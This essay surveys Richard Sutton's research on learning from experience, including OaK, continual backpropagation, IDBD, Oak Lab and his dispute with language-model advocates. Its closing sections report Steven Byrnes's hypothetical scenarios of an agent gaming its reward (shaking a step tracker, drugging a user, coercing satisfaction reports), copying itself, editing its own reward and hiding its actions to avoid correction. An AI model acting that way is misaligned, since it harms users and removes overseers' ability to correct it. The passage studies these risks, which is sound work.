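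Ring's thought experiment is a good answer to anyone who thinks that predictions about sensors can never be about more than sensors. It also partly meets Kearney and Oxton's demand, because the forecasts relate many possible actions to one another. But Ring wrote all 47 forecasts by hand, knowing in advance what walls and rooms are, and assumed a perfect learner with all the experience it needs. In a real robot, errors in the lower layers would carry over into its estimate of a doorway. Ring shows that forecasts can represent these concepts, but not that a robot could learn them. Spatial concepts are also a favourable case, since much of what matters about a wall is where one can go and what one bumps into.

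### The ball behind the screen

Knowledge of physical objects is less obviously about what the agent does. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008), a master's thesis that Sutton supervised, divides what infants learn about objects into existence, persistence and permanence.

*Existence* means that a ball does not vanish while an infant stares at it. Anna Koop represented the ball as a single bit that rarely changed. A learner came to expect the bit to stay the same, and its prediction that the bit would be on rose to 0.97. When the bit turned off, the prediction fell to 0.40 and then to 0.12. For a bit that changed at random, the prediction stayed at 0.50, so no change could be surprising.

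*Persistence* means that the ball is still there when the infant looks away. Here the agent predicted what it *would* see if it looked in the ball's direction. In one run the ball disappeared while the agent was looking elsewhere. The prediction stayed at 0.93 or above, a mistake a person would also make, until the agent looked again and it dropped to 0.23.

*Permanence* covers a ball hidden behind a screen, which the agent can't find with a single glance. Koop made the prediction depend on a search that ended when the agent found the ball or had tried every action a set number of times. Knowing that the ball is there then means knowing that the agent could do something to make it appear. With a similar search, the agent could tell an E from an F when its view was too small to show the whole letter.

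Koop did not claim to have a full model of objects. If someone swapped the ball for an identical one, the search would still succeed, because the prediction captures only that there is *a* ball behind the screen, not that it is the same ball. Kearney and Oxton made the same complaint about the wall eleven years later. The agent might tell the two balls apart by keeping a record of where each had been, but Koop's examples do not include such a record.

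### An agent that sets its own questions

Koop and Ring both chose what their agents would predict. How an agent could decide this for itself is an open problem, according to Ring. The problem is serious for Sutton, because if agents can't do this, people will remain the source of every concept. Sutton's proposed solution is the Oak architecture, also written OaK for "options and knowledge".

Suppose a household robot constructs a feature that is on whenever its battery is charging. OaK turns this feature into the subtask of reaching a state where the feature is on. The robot then learns an option for doing so, which we would call docking. Next it learns a model of the option, meaning predictions of how docking usually turns out from different places. It then plans with the model, for example to decide whether to clean the kitchen before docking. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton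 says the AI industry has "lost its way"*, features that help with planning become the basis for the next, more abstract generation of features. The robot might then construct a feature for being within easy reach of the dock.

Ring did much the same by hand, turning a forecast into a goal and then making forecasts about the resulting behaviour. OaK's test of usefulness also offers an answer to Kearney and Pilarski. The learner that merely followed the elbow's angle would contribute little to a plan, so the agent could discard it despite its low error. At the start, however, the agent has few good models and plans badly, so it may be unable to tell a worthless feature from one that would become useful several layers later.

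OaK is the eleventh of twelve steps in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which Sutton wrote with Michael Bowling and Pilarski. The tenth step introduces the progression from subtasks to planning, and the twelfth uses such agents to extend people's abilities. But in 2026, Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the second step, continual deep learning, was almost the most important because it would make the rest possible.

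### Has anyone learned a model and planned with it?

In the same conversation Sutton said that there were "no instances of learning the model and then planning with the model" in the field, though he seemed to allow for an odd counterexample. The claim is false as he stated it, and MuZero is a well-known counterexample. Google DeepMind published it in *Nature* in 2020, with Silver, Sutton's former student, as senior author. MuZero learned a model that predicted rewards, values and promising moves, and chose its actions by searching through that model. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without having the rules built in, and set a new standard on 57 Atari games.

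Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, immediately narrowed the claim: "At least not with self-discovered abstractions." This version is easier to defend. MuZero's model moves forward one action at a time and has nothing like "fly to another city", Sutton's example of a large action that people plan with. But MuZero learned its own internal description of each position, which is an abstraction of a kind. So Javed's version holds only if "abstractions" means extended ways of behaving. He evidently meant this, since he contrasted human models with those that predict the next second or millisecond.

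### Networks that stop learning

An agent running OaK's cycle would have to keep learning new features for as long as it operates, which current neural networks do badly. Training on new examples overwrites what they had already learned (*catastrophic forgetting*), and they gradually lose the ability to learn new things well (*loss of plasticity*).

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, studied the latter in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment they gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell apart two kinds of image from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained it on 600 images of each kind and tested it on 100 others of each before moving on to a new pair. With ordinary backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, accuracy fell from 89% on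 an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear network. The tasks were not getting harder, so the network itself must have deteriorated.

Their remedy was *continual backpropagation*. Ordinary backpropagation starts from random weights, and according to Sutton, training gradually uses up the variety they provide. The new method continually restores it by giving new random weights to a small fraction of the units that contribute least. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn through the whole series.

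This experiment does not show that continual backpropagation cures forgetting. The researchers tested the network on each pair right after training it on that pair, so it could forget every earlier pair without lowering its score. When Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", he was also relying on another idea, a separate step size for each weight. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely change them.

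The agent has to learn these step sizes too. Sutton published a method for this in 1992 called IDBD (incremental delta-bar-delta). For a simple network it changes each step size αᵢ as follows:

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(βᵢ)

Here δ is the current error, xᵢ is the input to the weight, hᵢ is a fading record of the weight's recent changes, and θ sets how fast the step sizes change. If the latest error pushes the weight in the same direction as its recent changes, the earlier steps were apparently too small, and αᵢ grows. If the direction keeps reversing, as it tends to with a noisy input, αᵢ shrinks.

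In *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta*, Günther, Ady and colleagues (2019) tested a version of the step-size method for temporal-difference learning on a prosthetic arm with 26 joints. It predicted about as well as ordinary temporal-difference learning with a carefully hand-tuned step size. Avoiding hand-tuning matters for a system meant to run thousands of predictions unattended. The learned step sizes also showed patterns typical of failing sensors. But these learners were linear, and adjusting step sizes throughout a deep network is harder.

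### Why learning would never finish

Sutton and Javed think that training an agent thoroughly and then stopping cannot work, because of the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Their simplest argument is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents cannot model each other completely, let alone everything else. Every agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and it does best if it keeps adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

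Koop had found evidence for this last point in Go, where a program that kept adapting to its recent experience played much better than one using the best fixed solution. The rules of Go never change, so the program gained by fitting its limited memory to the situation at hand, not by catching up with a changing world.

The hypothesis does not establish how much an agent loses when it stops learning. That loss depends on how varied the agent's tasks are and how well its fixed knowledge carries over to new ones, and neither can be inferred from the size of the world. A thermostat, for example, works in the same enormous world without learning anything.

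### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab on July 13, 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, the AI company founded by the game programmer John Carmack. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab's methods learn without storing or replaying data. This is a stricter requirement than the one for Horde's light-seeking robot, which learned from two passes through a recording.

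The lab ultimately hopes to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, with the agent learning and planning as it acts. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years. Sutton's supporting calculation assumes that computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, which would give a hundredfold improvement in ten years but only a tenfold one in five.

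Oak Lab's first research post introduced NetworkIDBD, a version of IDBD for neural networks, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Sutton and Javed compared it with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, on data that mixed a real pattern with noise. NetworkIDBD learned the pattern, while the standard method absorbed much of the noise. This result is progress on the Alberta Plan's early steps, but it does not test whether an agent can invent its own abstractions and plan with them. Sutton said he hoped to have a far better form of continual deep learning "in the next couple years". Javed expected performance to get worse before it got better, and gave this as a reason why the large laboratories, tied to their products, could not take the same path.

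## Experience or human data: the dispute over language models

While Sutton worked on agents that learn from their own sensations, most of the field worked on *large language models* (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained first to predict human-written text, a stage called *pretraining*, and then usually trained further. By 2025 such models could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, and no agent built on Sutton's plan could do anything similar. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton explained why they still expected learning from experience to take over.

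### The essay and its stricter co-author

Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people is enough for competence at many human tasks, but they doubt that it can take a system much further. Developers have used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model. Human data also lacks theorems and inventions that nobody has thought of yet. An agent therefore needs a source of data that improves as the agent does. Its own experience can provide such data, just as a chess program that plays against itself gets a stronger opponent whenever it improves.

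The essay predicts four features of future agents. They will live in one long *stream* of experience, rather than the short, separate conversations a chatbot typically handles. Their *actions and observations* will go beyond exchanging text with a person and could include operating a telescope. Their *rewards* will come from the measured consequences of what they do. They will *plan and reason* about those consequences in ways that aren't limited to human thinking. A health agent with all four might follow a user's sleep for months, predict how joining a gym would change it, and correct the prediction if it turned out wrong.

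The main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a form a program can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, and became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The human proofs were only about a thousandth of the total, but AlphaProof started from them, so it is also an example of human data helping a system begin to learn from experience.

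Sutton has been more critical of current technology on his own than in his essay with Silver. The essay says that "today's technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms" is already a powerful enough foundation. In 2026, according to The Decoder, Sutton said that deep learning needs "a thorough reworking" before it can provide "a solid foundation" for AI's more ambitious goals. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Sutton changed his mind or the essay was a compromise. Silver has since started his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised $1.1 billion to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*).

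### Starting from human text

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defended language models to Sutton by suggesting that pretraining gives them a *prior*, a stock of reasonable first guesses that reinforcement learning can then improve. Sutton disagreed, saying "You can't have prior knowledge if you don't have ground truth". A prior is an initial belief about the truth, he said, but a pretrained model has no goal, so nothing makes one reply better than another.

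This is a fair objection to pretraining alone, but reinforcement learning adds a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. When a model is rewarded for correct proofs, what it learned from text may help it find them. Sutton said in the same interview that people can give a reinforcement learner prior knowledge, because the reward provides a way to check it. His argument therefore doesn't rule out starting from a language model.

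In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel replied that nobody knows how to train a model to solve olympiad problems by reinforcement learning from scratch. A little information theory shows why. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A model that solves half its problems gets one bit per attempt, the most possible. A model that solves one in a thousand gets about 0.011 bits, nearly ninety times less. A network that starts by writing random symbols will almost never produce a proof, so the reward will tell it almost nothing.

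The same formula helps explain why Go was different. AlphaGo learned from human games before playing against itself, and it beat the best human players. AlphaZero used no human games and beat AlphaGo. Sutton takes this as evidence that human knowledge holds systems back, while Patel points out that AlphaGo was superhuman anyway and that AlphaZero used much more computing power. But in self-play one side wins even if both play at random, so a beginner gets close to a full bit of information from every game, more than most tasks outside games provide.

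Sutton also points to the squirrel, which learns about the world without going to school. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals do not learn from examples of the correct action, but he doubts that they start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has already prepared its brain. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, so Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution." Andrew Trask also argues, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, that relearning everything from scratch would take vastly more computation.

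Patel also thinks that a model must learn a lot about the world to predict text well. Sutton answered that it learns to predict what a person would say, which is different from what will happen. The difference is smaller than Sutton suggests, because a model has to predict how an experiment came out to predict the last line of a laboratory report. But the model did not run the experiment, and Patel concedes that pretraining does not specifically teach a model how its own actions will affect the world. He does not conclude that it has no world model, since that would define the term by how a system learned and ignore what it can do.

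### A positive and a negative example of the Bitter Lesson

LLM researchers often cite "The Bitter Lesson", which favors methods that exploit growing computation, to support their approach. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the essay's lesson, because they allowed an enormous increase in useful computation but depend on a finite supply of human text. Karpathy accepts much of the criticism, noting that people write the training text, select the examples for later training and choose the mix of tasks for reinforcement learning. He still calls the models "practically" in line with the essay, compared with much of what came before.

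Many laboratories hope to get around the shortage of text with synthetic data, which is training data generated by programs. Sutton considers this "a big mistake". Javed asked who would decide which synthetic data was good if all the engineers at the large laboratories went on holiday. In his example, training a drone to navigate by echoes, like a bat, would require experts to design suitable data, unless the drone learned from its own flights. This is a good argument against data that people have to design, but a weaker one against AlphaProof's 100 million proofs, which the system generated itself and a program checked.

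Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models eventually. When Patel asked why one could not start with a language model and add experience, Sutton said that this didn't have to be bad in principle but always had been in practice. He speculated that researchers become attached to the human knowledge. Later in the interview, he said the Bitter Lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70. The lesson therefore can't show that language models will be overtaken, and in December 2026 the strongest general-purpose systems still start from human text.

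### Novel and good at the same time

Sutton made a more specific argument in a recorded 2026 talk, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. He began with an old joke about a reviewer who finds a piece of research both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton thinks this describes generative AI, which learns to produce things that resemble its examples. In his view, the output is good when it stays close to the examples because the examples were good, but its departures from them are random.

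In his account, discovery takes three steps: *variation* produces candidates, *evaluation* identifies the good ones, and *selective retention* keeps them. A model trained only on examples has variation, because its output is partly random, but it has no way to evaluate what it produces. If someone asks for twenty pictures and keeps the best, the person has done the evaluating. Variation need not be blind, since scientists do not choose theories at random, but some uncertainty about the answer has to remain.

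Sutton accepts that AI can make discoveries. He credits AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with results that are both novel and good, and he acknowledges that developers have extended some language models beyond imitation. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026) explains that these systems work where their results can be tested, by whether a move helps to win the game, a proof checks or a program runs.

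AlphaFold, which is on Sutton's list, undermines his argument. It predicts the shapes of proteins, and it learned by supervised learning, mainly from shapes that experimenters had already determined. Yet it accurately predicted the shapes of proteins nobody had measured. Sutton could reply that a prediction becomes a discovery only when someone finds out that it is right. But he would then have to accept that systems trained by imitation can produce output that is both novel and good, even though they lack a way to recognise it.

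A much larger test came from mathematics in late 2026. A linear operator is a rule for transforming vectors, and a subspace is *invariant* if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For example, a rotation in three dimensions leaves its axis where it was. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space leaves some line invariant. A Hilbert space is a kind of space with lengths and angles. The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

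Per Enflo and Charles Read had found operators with no nontrivial invariant subspace in the 1980s, but only on the more general Banach spaces. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published an example on a Hilbert space, found by an internal version of its model Claude. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and the proof passed three separate proof checkers. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem, since a checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The result contradicts two human-written preprints from 2023.

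In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), more than 175,000 modules of the proof passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers.

These results are novel and good, and they show that a system built on human text can go beyond what people already know. They also make Sutton's claim to Patel that language models are "starting in the wrong place" hard to defend, at least for mathematics.

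The proofs do not refute his narrower claim about purely supervised models, because the leading laboratories now routinely add reinforcement learning after pretraining. They do not confirm it either, since a final check in Lean shows that an argument is correct but does not show how the model distinguished good ideas from bad ones while searching. The claim now matters less because it no longer describes the strongest systems.

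Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the empirical world holds up better. He told Patel that mathematics is more like standard planning, because one computes the consequences of assumptions, whereas in the physical world one has to learn them. Biologists, for example, have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to verify a new hypothesis.

Some evidence suggests that evaluation is the weak point there. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Hypotheses from reasoning models were as diverse as those of human authors, but all the models rarely proposed that an expected effect was absent. Language models acting as judges gave most hypotheses similar, fairly high ratings and strongly favoured those by language models for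 novelty. A small model trained on the scientists' preferences judged up to 27% better. However, the study measured what scientists thought of the hypotheses, not whether they were true.

### "Their weights never change"

Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital suggested to Sutton that chatbots already learn, since they remember things about their users and adapt within a conversation. He replied, "Their weights never change." A network forms new concepts by adjusting its weights, and Sutton wants that to continue as long as the system is in use.

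His essay with Silver is more permissive. They write in a footnote that an agent may adapt "by any means", including in context, where feedback changes the model's input but not its weights. By that standard, a programming agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries something else is already learning from experience.

Context can also outlast a conversation. Karpathy points to memory files, where an agent saves notes to reread later. For example, if an agent wrongly notes that a project's tests need a particular setting, the tests fail and the agent can correct the note. The note therefore satisfies the verification principle, but any false beliefs in the weights remain.

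When Patel raised the example of starting a new job, Sutton cited the big world hypothesis, since each job has its own clients with their own preferences. But a client's preferences can easily be written in a note. Javed gives the better example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk at all. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, and it is hard to imagine a set of notes that could replace that learning.

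Developers can also retrain a model from time to time. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, collects data from many users and updates its autocomplete model. Javed accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with "100,000 other people". Updating a model after every example would personalize it but also cause catastrophic forgetting, which is why Cursor uses large batches.

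Patel thinks a model might learn to decide when to train on something. He takes no position on whether this would work, and researchers have told him that the simplest version, training on everything the model observes, does not work very well. So context and retraining are clearly enough for some of what people learn on a job, but nobody has shown that they are enough for new skills and concepts. The two sides are closer on this point than the interview suggests. Patel expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first, but he expects their successors to follow Sutton's vision.

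### Rewards that users can adjust

An agent that learns from experience also needs a goal, and the essay argues that its reward should be *grounded*, or measured from the consequences of the agent's actions. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it gives a prejudgement, while someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward. Both signals come from people, but only the second would let an agent discover a good recipe that experts would reject.

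A single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose a scheme with two levels. Suppose a user wants to get fitter. At the lower level, the agent might maximise

R = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

At the upper level, the user says how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the weights. If the agent's nagging exhausts the user and they complain, the system reduces w₂. The essay suggests replacing this simple sum with a neural network so that the reward could combine many more signals. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

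Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give such agents safe goals, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn by reinforcement. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the scheme would fail. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, a capable agent could raise the count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Reducing w₂, the weight on steps, would make this less attractive, but the agent could still increase sleep by drugging the user. Byrnes thinks every available combination of signals would reward something dangerous, so a system for choosing among them wouldn't help. Rewarding the agent for the user's satisfaction doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent could force the user to report being satisfied.

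Byrnes also describes a problem that a perfect reward would not remove. An agent uses its learned value function to choose between plans, and that function may be wrong in situations unlike any the agent has met. Temporal-difference learning would correct the error only after the agent had carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward. The objection applies to Sutton's whole program, because learning by acting and observing is safe only if people can recover from the agent's mistakes.

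Silver and Sutton rely on gradual correction. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would have its reward changed at signs of human concern, well before it used up the Earth's resources. Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents this way, but he expects it to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. His examples show that success with weak agents would be poor evidence about strong ones. They do not prove that every reward function fails, and he believes that a safe one probably exists.

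Byrnes also gives a reason to keep human data that is unrelated to performance. He thinks today's language models are fairly kind largely because they imitate people, most of whom are kind, and that an agent that learned mainly from grounded rewards would not inherit this trait. The essay itself concedes that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

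Silver and Sutton compare their scheme to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. They admit that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". The scheme also leaves people with a kind of maintenance that Sutton has spent 25 years trying to spare them, because an agent can test its predictions without help but needs people to tell it whether its reward measures what they wanted.
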